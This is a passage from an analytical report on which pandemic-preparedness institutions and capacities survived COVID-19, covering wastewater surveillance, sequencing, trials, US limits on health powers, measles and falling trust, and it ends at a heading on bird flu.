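HERA is the nearest European equivalent of BARDA in the United States. In June 2022, about a month after mpox began spreading in Europe, it ordered some 110,000 doses of vaccine for EU countries, which had no joint supply. It also pays manufacturers about €160 million a year to keep vaccine production capacity ready. Its funding is less secure than its record justifies. In 2024 EU governments took €1 billion from the health programme that supplies much of HERA's budget, largely to help fund support for Ukraine. The Commission has also proposed merging that programme into a broader competitiveness fund after 2027, where preparedness would compete with industrial policy for money.

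The United Kingdom dismantled some of its best pandemic institutions while the party that created them was still in power. The Vaccine Taskforce had brought in outside experts to choose and buy vaccines early, and in December 2020 the country became the first to authorise the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. Ministers merged the taskforce into other offices in 2022. That April they sold the Vaccines Manufacturing and Innovation Centre, a publicly funded plant near Oxford, to the American company Catalent, which later halted work on the site. The government then signed a ten-year partnership with Moderna, which has built a factory on the same campus. Britain has recovered some manufacturing capacity, but that capacity depends on one company and one technology.

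The UK Health Security Agency survived the 2024 change of government. That July, the official Covid Inquiry found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, an influenza outbreak whose spread planners assumed they could not stop. It made ten recommendations, including a national exercise at least every three years and an independent statutory body to oversee preparedness. The government ran a large exercise, Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025, but it had not committed to creating the statutory body in its formal response to the Inquiry. Holding an exercise is also weak evidence of preparedness, since Exercise Cygnus exposed serious problems in 2016 and many of them remained when COVID-19 arrived.

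Australia and Japan moved more slowly and gave their agencies a firmer legal basis. Australia's Labor Party promised a national disease control centre in the 2022 election, opened an interim version inside the health department in 2024 and passed the law establishing it in 2025. Japan merged its infectious disease institute with a large medical research centre to bring laboratory scientists and hospital doctors into one organisation. Neither agency has yet faced a serious outbreak or a new governing party that opposed it.

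Africa CDC opened in 2017, after the West African Ebola outbreak, but gained authority during the COVID-19 pandemic. In August 2024 it declared mpox a continental emergency, one day before WHO declared an international one. Africa CDC has less control over supplies because Africa imports nearly all of its vaccines.

Judging by these agencies, the United States seems to be an outlier in how openly its government attacked what it had built. Most of the new bodies elsewhere still exist, on modest budgets, which fits Downs's prediction about institutions well.

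### Mpox and Ebola

Mpox is the clearest international test so far, because a vaccine already existed. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which WHO and the World Bank set up in 2018, reports in *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) that mpox vaccines took almost two years to reach affected low-income countries, compared with 17 months for COVID-19 vaccines. The comparison is worse than it looks, because the COVID-19 figure includes the time taken to invent and test a vaccine, while the mpox delay came from buying, approving and delivering one. HERA's quick purchase in 2022 shows that manufacturing speed was not the only obstacle. In a study of mpox from autumn 2026, the Independent Panel argued that an emergency is a sign that outbreak control has already failed, according to International Health Policies' *IHP news 905* (2026).

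Ebola is harder to interpret. An outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, one of the viruses that cause the disease, became an international emergency on May 17, 2026. According to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the Democratic Republic of Congo had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths by December 2, making this the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record. Health workers were following up 79 to 84% of patients' contacts each week, below their 95% target.

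Lack of preparedness is only part of the reason. Cullinan (2026), in *Six Months Into Ebola Bundibugyo Outbreak, Conflict Is Biggest Obstacle To Response*, reports that fighting is among the biggest obstacles, and the Ebola vaccine that countries had stockpiled was designed for a different virus. But WHO also lists insufficient transport and other resource shortages, and its contingency fund was nearly empty when the outbreak began. That month the United Kingdom, which was cutting its own aid budget, told WHO's executive board that the emergency programme urgently needed more resources.

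The Monitoring Board concluded in May 2026 that the world is not safer from pandemics than it was a decade ago, because "reforms have not kept pace with rising pandemic risk" (quoted in Scientific American's *The world is more at risk of a pandemic now*). Governments could still have made some real gains since 2019, but the conclusion is harder to reconcile with the idea that COVID-19 frightened them into doing enough.

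In October 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration acknowledging that governments are unprepared, by 153 votes to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina against. *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the declaration puts the annual funding gap at $15 billion, higher than the 2022 estimate, and that campaigners who welcomed it found few commitments with a number or a date. The Monitoring Board had asked for a permanent independent body to track such promises, because its own mandate ends in 2026.

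## Which capacities from COVID-19 have lasted?

People still use some practices they learned during the pandemic, which counting offices and budgets can miss. Laboratories test sewage for viruses, pharmacies sell home tests for COVID-19 and flu, and doctors treat severe COVID-19 with a cheap steroid. These practices are the best evidence that the warning partly worked.

| Capacity | 2019 | Peak | Latest position |
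|---|---|---|---|
| US wastewater monitoring | No national network | 1,967 sites in 2023 | About 1,300 sites in June 2026 |
| Genome sequencing in African public health laboratories | About 7 countries | Roughly 40 countries by 2024 | Still heavily dependent on donors |
| US home tests for respiratory viruses | None on open sale | Hundreds of millions mailed free from 2022 | On sale, but the free programme stopped in 2025 |
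| Large simple drug trials | A few standing networks | RECOVERY, in about 175 UK hospitals by mid-2020 | RECOVERY has moved on to flu and other pneumonias |
| Faster regulatory review | Emergency powers, seldom used | Vaccine decisions within weeks | Procedures remain, but regulators use them unevenly |
| Indoor air standards | Minimums not designed to control infection | ASHRAE 241, published in 2023 | Mostly voluntary, with no national count of buildings |

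### Finding infections in sewage

Researchers had tracked polio through sewage long before COVID-19, but the United States had no national network until the CDC launched one in September 2020. *Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024* (Mark-Carew, Bias and colleagues, 2026) counts 295 sites in 2020, covering about 12% of the population, and 1,871 in 2024, covering about 45%. By June 2026, about 1,300 sites served 144 million people, or about 42% of the population, according to *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026), an article in The Sick Times, a long COVID news site. Coverage has therefore fallen much less than the number of sites. The two sources also count sites differently, since Mark-Carew and colleagues include those that reported for only part of a year.

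Infected people shed genetic material from the virus when they use the toilet or wash. At most sites, workers combine wastewater collected at several times into one sample, usually before treatment. A laboratory then measures the concentration of viral genes, typically within two or three days. To compare places, the CDC converts each concentration into a "viral activity level". CDC's *Using the Wastewater Viral Activity Level* describes the central step, which amounts to

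Level above baseline = (log *C* − log *B*) / *s*,

where *C* is the current concentration, *B* is a typical low concentration at that site and *s* is the standard deviation of the site's logged readings. For an established site, *B* is the value that exceeds the lowest 10% of readings from the past two years. The CDC caps extreme readings, averages each site's results for the week, and uses the middle value among sites to represent a state.

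The result shows whether infections are probably rising. Estimating how many people are infected requires a further assumption about how much virus people shed, which varies between people and variants. *Dr. Ruth Report, 11/22/26* (Crystal, 2026) cites an estimate that 1 in 41 Americans was infectious in early November 2026, but the figure's precision is misleading. The baseline can also hide a lasting problem, because if a virus spreads widely for two years, the level counted as "low" rises too.

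Rain is another difficulty because it dilutes the sewage. Laboratories can adjust for the daily flow, but the National Academies' *Increasing the Utility of Wastewater-based Disease Surveillance for Public Health Action* (2024) warns that waiting for treatment plants to share flow data can delay results. In August 2025 the CDC stopped making such adjustments because it wanted changes in the level to reflect the virus rather than the adjustment, and thought a simpler calculation would produce fewer errors.

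Wastewater monitoring has helped with several outbreaks since 2022. When polio reappeared in New York State that year, sewage testing showed how far it had spread. Doctors could not have learned this from patients, because most polio infections cause no symptoms. Marc Johnson, a virologist at the University of Missouri, told The Sick Times that his team and others had found the COVID-19 variant BA.3.2 in wastewater from about 20 states before anyone found it in an American patient.

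*Genotype-Specific Detection of Measles Virus Using Wastewater Surveillance* (Shafer, 2026) describes two unrelated measles cases in Wisconsin in February 2026. Sewage testing detected one before anyone reported it but missed the other, which belonged to a different genetic type. Officials later released a laboratory procedure that detects that type better, according to ASHE, a hospital engineering society. But early detection only helps if people act on it. *U.S. measles outbreak prompts bipartisan call for more wastewater testing* (The Sumter Item, 2026) reports that the United States lost its measles elimination status in late 2026 despite having a wastewater testing network.

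The network's main weakness is its funding. The federal government spent more than $500 million of COVID-19 relief on it between 2021 and 2024, but Congress gave it no dedicated regular budget. After Congress passed the fiscal 2026 spending law, Water Online's *National Wastewater Surveillance System Funding Appears Secure For 2026* (2026) reported that the funding no longer seemed at risk. But in May a CDC official said the programme was running on unspent pandemic money, according to the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* (2026). The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) warned that no money would remain for the national programme after September 30.

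The network continued past that deadline. On September 28, the CDC awarded the company Verily a new testing contract, though CDC's *National Wastewater Data for Respiratory Viruses* (2026) warned of a brief gap at about 200 sites. Ladyzhets's *National COVID-19 trends, December 1* (2026) reports that the CDC was still publishing national results in December and that its forecasting centre was using other data to estimate where cases were growing. Several states have enough money to continue until at least mid-2027, but most of those that answered The Sick Times said all their money came from CDC grants.

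The ASM and other groups asked Congress for at least $120 million a year to fund the network, or about 35 cents per American. The research organisation RAND estimated that the network could bring a net benefit of nearly $1,500 per person in the first year of another pandemic like COVID-19. If such a pandemic has a 1% chance of starting in any year (the lower estimate given earlier), the expected benefit is about $15 per person a year. Even if RAND's estimate were ten times too high, the expected benefit would be about four times the amount requested.

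Some governments abroad have given wastewater monitoring a firmer basis. The European Union has made sampling mandatory, according to *Wastewater based surveillance framework* (2025), and its members have until July 31, 2027 to write the rules into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/3019* (2024). The link to the pandemic is unusually clear, because a text of the directive from the Council of the EU mentions tracking "the COVID-19 virus and its variants". Australia has chosen 48 sites for a national programme that its COVID-19 inquiry recommended. The Australian Centre for Disease Control's *National Wastewater Surveillance Program* (2026) gives an initial term of three years, and the public dashboard had not opened by October 2026. England, by contrast, ended its COVID-19 sewage programme, which had covered most of the population, in March 2022 and kept only more limited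 testing for polio.

### Sequencing and data sharing

Sequencing reads a virus's genetic code, which lets scientists follow its mutations and work out which cases belong to the same outbreak. Before the pandemic, African countries often sent samples abroad for sequencing. Africa CDC and its donors started a programme in 2020 to supply machines and training, and by early 2022 African laboratories had shared more than 100,000 sequences of the COVID-19 virus. They shared many of them through GISAID, a database founded in 2008 for influenza, which requires users to credit the laboratories that supply data.

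Sequencing skills used during COVID-19 carried over to other diseases. After mpox began spreading in the Congolese mining town of Kamituga in 2023, scientists at the country's national research institute and their partners sequenced samples and identified a new branch of the virus, clade Ib. Its mutations suggested sustained spread between people. Health authorities therefore knew they faced a new kind of outbreak before clade Ib reached several neighbouring countries in mid-2024. Some of this skill predated COVID-19, since the institute had already used sequencing against Ebola.

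Laboratories can keep their machines for years, but they need a constant supply of chemicals, most of them imported. The aid cuts described in the previous section therefore threaten the number of samples laboratories can process more than their expertise. A country may look well equipped in a survey but be unable to sequence many samples in an outbreak.

### Home tests

In 2019 Americans could buy a home test for HIV but not for any respiratory virus. The FDA authorised the first COVID-19 home test for sale without a prescription in December 2020. The government began mailing free tests to households in January 2022 and stopped taking orders in March 2025.

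Home tests have become an ordinary product. Manufacturers now sell tests that check for both flu and COVID-19, and Crystal, a physician, describes buying some online before Thanksgiving in 2026. People can learn within minutes whether to stay home or seek treatment. But access to free tests has declined, and officials learn less from testing because few people report their home results. Wastewater has therefore become more important as a measure of spread.

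### Drug trials and faster approval

Britain's RECOVERY trial showed that hospitals could quickly find out, during an emergency, which drugs worked. It started in March 2020 and recruited more than 11,000 patients at about 175 hospitals in around three months. The organisers kept the work simple. Staff entered a few details on a website, which randomly assigned each consenting patient to usual care or usual care plus a drug. Researchers followed most patients through existing health records.

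In June the trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3% of those assigned the drug died within 28 days, compared with 41.4% of those receiving usual care. The drug prevented about one death for every eight ventilated patients treated. Among patients who needed oxygen but not a ventilator, deaths fell from 26.2% to 23.3%. Patients who needed no oxygen did not benefit, and the drug may have harmed them. Doctors could not have worked out this pattern reliably from experience, because patients who get a drug often differ from those who do not.

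RECOVERY also showed that several popular treatments, including hydroxychloroquine, did not reduce deaths. Doctors learned little from many other trials. Two FDA officials, Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock, found that only about 5% of the treatment arms in COVID-19 drug trials worldwide were both randomised and large enough to give a useful answer.

Researchers have become faster at starting trials since COVID-19. When Sudan virus, a relative of the best-known Ebola virus, spread in Uganda in 2022, experimental vaccines arrived only as the outbreak was ending. In 2025, Uganda began a vaccine trial four days after declaring another outbreak, because researchers had already stored doses and agreed on a plan. The outbreak was too small to show whether the vaccine worked. Earlier Ebola outbreaks contributed at least as much to the faster start as COVID-19 did.

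Regulators also learned to save time through rolling reviews, in which they examine data as it arrives instead of waiting for a complete application. The method existed before 2020, but COVID-19 gave regulators far more practice with it. In 2022, the European Union made its medicines regulator's emergency task force permanent.

An agency may have a fast procedure and not use it. The United States had licensed an mpox vaccine in 2019, but WHO did not approve one until September 2024, two years after its first mpox emergency began, and major international buyers generally wait for WHO's approval. The FDA's initial refusal to review Moderna's flu vaccine was also unrelated to how quickly its scientists could read the data.

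### Indoor air

Cleaner indoor air is the weakest example of lasting progress. In 2023 ASHRAE, the American society of heating and ventilation engineers, published Standard 241, which sets targets for controlling airborne infection. During periods of high risk, a classroom should supply each person with 40 cubic feet of clean air per minute, roughly three times the usual minimum in American ventilation standards. Fresh air, well-filtered air and air treated with germ-killing ultraviolet light all count towards the target, so building owners can meet it with portable filters instead of replacing a whole ventilation system.

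The standard gives engineers an agreed answer to how much clean air a room needs, but most building owners have no obligation to provide it, because the standard is voluntary unless an owner or a local building code adopts it. No national register records which buildings comply. Some schools made improvements before the standard appeared. In a CDC survey in early 2022, about 38% of American public schools had replaced or upgraded their ventilation systems since the pandemic began, and 28% used portable high-grade filters in classrooms. Those upgrades may protect pupils for years, but they do not show that schools meet the 2023 targets.

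### Why some capacities survive

The simplest explanation is everyday use, though it may lead people to restore a capacity only after they have lost it. Wastewater sites now test for flu and measles, and combined home tests are useful every winter. American hospitals' reports on beds and respiratory admissions were also useful every winter, but the federal requirement to submit them lapsed in spring 2024. It returned that November in a reduced form.

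A commercial market can keep a product available, but it offers individual suppliers little security. Lucira filed for bankruptcy in February 2023, two days before the FDA authorised its combined flu and COVID-19 home test. Cue Health, another prominent home-test maker, closed in 2024. In wastewater monitoring, the CDC is such a large customer that its decisions can disrupt the market. When the agency tried to replace its contractor Biobot with Verily in 2023, a quarter of CDC-sponsored sites shut down while Biobot appealed, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Detecting COVID-19 gets murkier ahead of winter months*.

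Low running costs don't explain much about which capacities lasted either. The White House pandemic office cost very little because it had fewer than 20 staff, but it still stood empty for about a year.

Capacities held by professional communities last better, because members take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. Doctors will keep using dexamethasone even if the RECOVERY trial loses its funding. But experts cannot keep a service running if others stop supplying the data it depends on. Truthdig's *As Cases Rise, COVID Data Quietly Vanishes* reports that Johns Hopkins University closed its widely used COVID-19 tracker in March 2023, citing a slowdown in reporting by the states.

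Freedom from partisan conflict looks like a better explanation than low political visibility for why some programmes have lasted. Low visibility might protect a programme from the hostility that mRNA vaccines met, but it didn't save England's sewage network, and ABC News' *CDC's new director is pressed to do something about its zombie programs* (2026) describes several CDC programmes that kept their funding from Congress but had no staff to run them. American wastewater monitoring has gained from attention. Republican and Democratic senators sponsor a bill to expand it, and Kennedy told senators that more of it was "very personally important to me". This support has limits, since the administration he serves had proposed cutting the programme from $125 million to $25 million in fiscal 2026, according to *Take Action By Jan 30!*, an appeal by the advocacy group People's CDC.

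None of these features is enough alone, and with so few cases nobody can say how much each contributes. The clearest difference is that knowledge has lasted better than funding. Treatment results, laboratory methods and engineering standards have mostly outlasted the pandemic's offices and budgets. Philanthropy can fill some gaps. WastewaterSCAN, a university project funded by a gift to Stanford, kept reporting when CDC data were largely unavailable in October 2025 (The Sick Times, *National COVID-19 trends, October 14*, 2025), but it covers far fewer places than the CDC's network. National monitoring, routine sequencing in poor countries and hospital staff who can start a trial at short notice all need public money every year, including years without an emergency.

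## Why did the pandemic produce a backlash against public health?

Since 2020 the United States has also weakened some defences that existed before COVID-19, and neglect alone cannot explain this. State legislatures have limited the powers of health officers, fewer parents have vaccinated their children against measles, and the federal government has dismissed its panel of vaccine advisers.

### New limits on health powers

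In the United States, the power to close businesses or order quarantines belongs mostly to the states, which had long let governors and health officials use it in emergencies. In 2021, legislators in 47 states introduced bills to limit that power, according to The Nation's Health. Moran-McCabe and Baumle (2022), in *Sentinel Surveillance of Emerging Laws Limiting Public Health Emergency Orders*, counted 21 states where at least one such law took effect between January 1, 2021 and May 20, 2022. Journalists at Kaiser Health News had already counted at least 26 such states in 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *At least 26 states have limited public health powers during pandemic*. They found that 17 states had restricted COVID-19 vaccine mandates or passports and 16 had limited officials' power to order masks, quarantine or isolation.

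Kansas acted first in 2021. It took away its governor's power to close businesses in a public health emergency, according to Network for Public Health Law's *Public Health Authority*, and let counties adopt weaker rules than the governor's. Anyone harmed by an order could sue, and a judge had to hold a hearing within 72 hours and strike the order down unless it was narrowly tailored and used the least restrictive means. American courts usually reserve that standard for laws that limit fundamental rights. It is very hard to meet early in an outbreak, when nobody knows how a virus spreads or which milder measure might be enough.

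Indiana's legislators overrode the governor's veto to let elected county commissioners, rather than judges, review local health orders. David Welsh, the health officer of rural Ripley County, said that people immediately stopped reporting violations to him because they knew the commissioners could overrule him. He was thinking of leaving after more than 25 years. Truthout's *Over Half of States Have Rolled Back Public Health Powers During Pandemic* reports that at least 303 public health leaders had retired, resigned or lost their jobs since the pandemic began.

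Supporters of such laws have a reasonable case, because emergency powers exist for short crises and some governors used them for more than a year. James Hodge, a public health lawyer at Arizona State University, told Stein (2026) that the changes build accountability into the use of very restrictive measures. But many legislators wrote these laws with one disease in mind. The Network for Public Health Law's *State Laws Limiting Public Health Protections* (2022) calls them reactive and piecemeal, and warns that they will hamper everyday public health work. For example, a complete ban on mask requirements would apply even to patients with active tuberculosis.

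Federal courts narrowed national powers too. In August 2021 the Supreme Court ended a CDC ban on evictions. The agency had relied on a 1944 law that allows measures to stop disease spreading between states, but the majority thought this covered measures such as fumigation and pest control, not housing policy. In January 2022 the Court blocked a rule that would have required about 84 million workers at larger companies to be vaccinated or tested weekly, but it allowed a separate vaccine mandate for staff at health facilities that take federal money. Congress could grant the missing powers explicitly but has shown little interest in doing so.

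### Vaccination and the return of measles

The share of American kindergartners who had received the required doses of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine fell from 95.2% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.4% in 2025–26, according to CDC's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* (updated August 2026).

A drop of 2.8 percentage points matters because measles is so contagious. If one case would infect *R* others in a population without immunity, outbreaks die out only when the immune share exceeds 1 − 1/*R*. For measles, *R* is around 15, so about 93% of people must be immune. Two vaccine doses protect about 97% of those who get them, so a community needs roughly 96% coverage. Health agencies usually aim for 95%, and all but 11 states are now below that, according to Georgetown CCF's *New CDC Data Shows Increase in Vaccine Exemptions and Less Vaccine Coverage* (2026).

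The share of kindergartners with an exemption from at least one vaccine rose to 4.2%, the fourth record high in a row, according to Education Week (2026). Medical exemptions have not increased since 2019–20, so religious and personal exemptions account for the whole rise. But refusal is only part of the problem. About 280,000 kindergartners had no proof of full MMR vaccination and only 155,000 had an exemption from any vaccine, so at least 125,000 lacked proof for some other reason, such as missed appointments or paperwork.

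Some of this began before COVID-19. Vaccine exemptions had already climbed to about 2.5%, and in 2019 the United States had 1,274 measles cases, the most since 1992. One outbreak in New York lasted nearly a year. A country loses its measles elimination status when the same strain circulates for at least 12 months, so the United States narrowly kept the status it had held since 2000.

The United States lost its measles elimination status on November 17, 2026. Contagion Live's *It's Official* (2026) reports 5,412 confirmed cases in 2026 by November 12, compared with 2,289 in all of 2025. State health departments had counted 10 deaths, and 96% of cases were in people who were unvaccinated or whose vaccination status was unknown. American politics cannot be the whole explanation, because Canada lost its status in 2025, according to the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2025). Mexico and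 Bolivia lost theirs on the same day as the United States, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026).

### The vaccine committee

Since 1964 the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the government on who should receive which vaccines. Its recommendations influence what insurers cover, and it decides which vaccines a federal programme provides free to poorer children. In June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members and appointed new ones, arguing that this was necessary to restore public confidence.

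In January 2026 the government overhauled the childhood vaccine schedule, using Denmark's shorter one as its model, according to Techdirt. According to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026), medical societies had sued over the qualifications of Kennedy's new vaccine advisers and how he chose them, and in March a federal court blocked both the appointments and the new schedule. The administration appealed, and in June it gave the advisory committee a new charter with a narrower role in recommending vaccines. In October, one appeals judge said he could not tell what authority the March order rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*.

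The committee was still unable to meet that autumn. Rochelle Walensky, who led the CDC under Biden, said this left nobody to decide whether babies in areas with measles should get an extra early dose. The CDC had not discussed its recommendations for seasonal respiratory vaccines since 2024. Professional societies now publish their own advice, but they cannot decide what the free programme covers. HHS is accepting nominations for new members until the end of 2026. Kennedy still recommends the MMR vaccine, but the country has spent much of its worst measles year in decades without a working committee, after relying on one for 60 years.

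### How far trust fell

The best long-running survey series on trust comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks people how much confidence they have in various groups "to act in the best interests of the public". Its October 2025 survey reached 5,111 adults. About half answered the question about scientists, and about half answered the one about medical scientists. The table draws on Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 182* (2026) and combines the answers "a great deal" and "a fair amount".

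| Group | 2016 | Jan 2019 | Apr 2020 | Nov 2020 | Dec 2021 | Oct 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 76% | 86% | 87% | 84% | 78% | 77% |
| Medical scientists | 84% | 87% | 89% | 85% | 78% | 79% |
| The military | 79% | 82% | 83% | 83% | 74% | 76% |
| School principals | 66%* | 77% | 83% | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Elected officials | 27% | 36% | 36% | 36% | 24% | 28% |

*In 2016 Pew asked about principals and superintendents together.

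Confidence in scientists fell 9 points between January 2019 and October 2025, but confidence in the other groups in the table fell 6 to 8. Americans lost trust in institutions in general, and only slightly more in scientists. By October 2025, confidence in scientists was about the same as in 2016, though confidence in medical scientists was 5 points lower. *The surprising truth about trust in science* also treats the decline as part of a wider loss of trust. It cites the General Social Survey, in which more than 80% of Americans have expressed at least some confidence in the scientific community for 50 years, although the share with a great deal of confidence fell sharply in 2022.

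These averages hide a large gap between the parties. The share of Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell by 22 percentage points between April 2020 and December 2021 and has changed little since, according to Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* In the latest survey, 65% of Republicans had that level of confidence, compared with 90% of Democrats.

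*Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues, 2024) found a much steeper fall. In surveys of 443,455 adults, the share with "a lot" of trust in physicians and hospitals dropped from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024. Trust fell in every demographic group studied. After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, people with a lot of trust had about five times the odds of having been vaccinated against COVID-19 as people with none.

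The size of that fall is uncertain. Participants came from paid online panels, not a random sample. The question also changed. Until August 2022 it was whether doctors and hospitals would "do the right thing" about the coronavirus outbreak, and after that whether they would do what is right in general. Perlis and colleagues put both versions to 4,001 people and found that the answers correlated strongly (0.76), but the two versions could still produce different levels of trust. April 2020 was also an unusual starting point. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who rated doctors' ethics highly jumped from 65% in 2019 to 77% in 2020, although by 2023 it was well below the 2019 level.

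Trust in the health agencies has recently fallen under leaders who promised to restore it. According to Partnership to End Addiction, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that the share of Americans who trusted the CDC, FDA and NIH fell from 74 to 76% in 2024 to 60 to 62% in February 2026. About four in ten were confident that Kennedy gave trustworthy health information, while two-thirds were confident in the agencies' career scientists.

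### Which explanation fits?

Party loyalty best explains where the backlash happened. Medical Xpress (2021) lists eleven states that had limited the authority of governors and of both state and local health officials, and Republicans controlled the legislature in every one. But party loyalty does not explain why Republicans turned against public health measures. George W. Bush's administration had included closures in its pandemic plans, and in 2014 Republican politicians accused President Obama of being too lax about Ebola.

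Another reason must have been that people could see the burdens of the response, such as closed schools, but could not identify the people it saved. If burdens alone had caused the backlash, however, it should have been strongest where restrictions lasted longest. Those were mostly Democratic states, where trust in scientists held up better and legislatures passed fewer limits on public health powers. Voters also re-elected nearly all the governors who ran in 2022, whatever their pandemic policies.

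Officials also made mistakes. *In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, argues that false claims about vaccines damaged trust. The original trials did not test whether vaccination stopped people from infecting others, but Macedo and Lee recall in *ABC Interview* (Vanable, 2025) that Walensky said in 2021 that vaccinated people "do not carry the virus", and that Fauci called them "dead ends" for it. That summer the virus spread quickly among vaccinated people in Provincetown, Massachusetts. The government still went ahead with workplace rules that required regular tests only for unvaccinated workers.

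The timing partly supports Macedo and Lee. Confidence in scientists fell by 3 points between April and November 2020 and by another 6 in the following year, when officials made these claims and introduced the mandates. Yet Democrats heard the same claims and mostly kept their confidence. The mistakes probably did the most damage among people who already had reason to doubt the officials.

Some of those reasons came from organised campaigns and partisan media. Fox News cast doubt on masks in the summer of 2020, and the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts model bills, circulated one to limit emergency powers. In Kingdon's terms, the pandemic opened a policy window, and the council had a proposal ready. It is harder to measure how many people the media persuaded, because people choose outlets they already agree with.

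Much of the distrust had little to do with the pandemic. Perlis and colleagues examined answers from 200 people with little or no trust in doctors and hospitals. The most common complaint, from 35%, was that doctors and hospitals put money before patients. Another 28% described poor care or negligence. The pandemic probably gave existing distrust a political outlet. Party loyalty then helped turn that distrust into laws and appointments.

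### The case for restraint

Macedo and Lee believe the country had sensible pandemic plans and abandoned them, so they reject the idea that it failed to learn. In documents written before 2020, planners doubted that broad closures would work and predicted that they would hurt the poor most. A 2006 Institute of Medicine report warned that frightened politicians would adopt such measures "even in the absence of proven benefits". As late as mid-March 2020, Tom Frieden, a former CDC director, questioned whether the benefits of closing schools justified the harm to society. Macedo and Lee date the wholesale change in expert opinion to late April, after governors had imposed the closures.

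Macedo and Lee blame class as well as politics. Academics, journalists and officials could work from home, so they easily overlooked the costs to people who could not. About a third of workers had to keep going to their workplaces, poorer pupils lost the most learning, and many small businesses closed for good. Sweden kept schools open for children under 16 without unusual harm to pupils or teachers. In the United States, an area's party leaning was a better predictor of how long its schools stayed closed than local infections or the strength of teachers' unions. Macedo and Lee also compare states and find that stricter rules were not associated with fewer deaths.

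Their other complaint is about how dissent was treated. In October 2020 Jay Bhattacharya, Martin Kulldorff and Sunetra Gupta published the Great Barrington Declaration, which called for protecting the people at highest risk while everyone else resumed normal life and built up immunity. In a sympathetic review of the book, Peterson (2025) argues that the proposal was scientifically respectable and that Fauci and Francis Collins, then head of the NIH, persuaded the media to ignore it.

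Two of the three people who wrote the declaration later gained federal positions, Bhattacharya at the NIH and Kulldorff among Kennedy's new vaccine advisers. At his confirmation hearing, Bhattacharya said that science should inform people rather than give them orders. In a November 2025 essay in *City Journal*, he and his deputy Matthew Memoli argued that the old approach of collecting and studying dangerous viruses had failed, and that improving people's general health was better preparation. Officials who believe this can cut a preparedness programme and regard the cut as a lesson from COVID-19.

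They have also made a reform of their own. On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an order on "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that could make a pathogen deadlier or more contagious. It stopped federal funding for such work in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and paused funding in the United States until officials wrote a new policy. Scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. At the signing, Bhattacharya said many scientists believed this research had caused the pandemic. Nobody has established whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals, but the case for the order holds either way, because a laboratory accident could start the next pandemic. The new policy is long overdue, which is the order's main weakness so far.

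### What the critics' opponents say

The fullest reply is *Reflections and Revisionism* (2026) by Wendy Parmet, a public health lawyer who helped write a prominent open letter in March 2020 on the pandemic response. She accepts some of the criticism, agreeing that experts were slow to recognise that the virus was airborne, wrongly discouraged masks at first and sometimes forgot how hard the virus would be to control. She also calls Collins and Fauci's efforts to quell the debate troubling.

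But Parmet thinks Macedo and Lee blame the wrong people. Governors set the rules, and 26 of the 50 were Republicans. By the summer of 2020 most states were closer to the declaration's approach than to its opponents'. Many reopened bars before schools, against public health experts' advice, which suggests that business owners had more influence than academics. Macedo and Lee also say little about the relief laws, which helped many of the people they describe as forgotten.

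The evidence on whether restrictions reduced deaths is not clear-cut. States are hard to compare because infections cross their borders, people ignore some rules, and many stay at home without an order. One systematic review found that lockdowns reduced the impact of COVID-19 but had notable unwanted effects, and a separate study of American states linked restrictions to fewer deaths. It is therefore wrong to say that the restrictions plainly achieved nothing, but neither finding shows that every measure did more good than harm, and prolonged school closures are especially hard to defend.

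The declaration's alternative also had serious problems. More than 176 million Americans had at least one condition that put them at high risk, so protecting them this way would have meant separating more than half the country from the rest. More Americans died of COVID-19 after most restrictions ended than in 2020, though the declaration's supporters had expected immunity to end the crisis fairly quickly.

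### One disaster, several lessons

COVID-19 frightened people for different reasons, and they wanted different things, though advocates of warning shots tend to assume that people frightened by the same event will want the same protection.

| What went wrong | Remedy | Result in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The country lacked vaccines, tests and trained staff | Permanent capacity to detect and treat outbreaks | New offices and programmes, many of them now smaller |
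| Officials imposed heavy costs on weak evidence | Limits on emergency powers | Laws in at least 21 states by May 2022 |
| Risky research may have caused the pandemic | Stricter control of laboratories | The May 2025 order, still without its new policy |
| False information turned people against vaccines | Better communication and independent advice | Medical societies publishing their own vaccine guidance |

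The four accounts are compatible, and each contains some truth, but each administration has acted mainly on the account its own supporters favor and cut back what the other built. In this respect, COVID-19 resembles school shootings, where rival explanations prevent reform, more than the *Exxon Valdez* spill, where the cause was obvious and Congress could agree on a remedy. A warning shot can produce lasting protection only if people broadly agree on how bad the harm was, what caused it, and what would prevent it.

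Democrats and Republicans may not need to agree on the origin of COVID-19 to agree on a remedy. The Biden administration published its own rules for risky pathogen research in May 2024 without claiming that a laboratory had caused the pandemic, so both parties wanted tighter control of the same experiments. But Trump ordered officials to replace those rules one day before they were due to take effect, so a remedy that both parties supported had to start again after a change of government.

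## Was the response to bird flu in US dairy cattle better for the experience of COVID-19?

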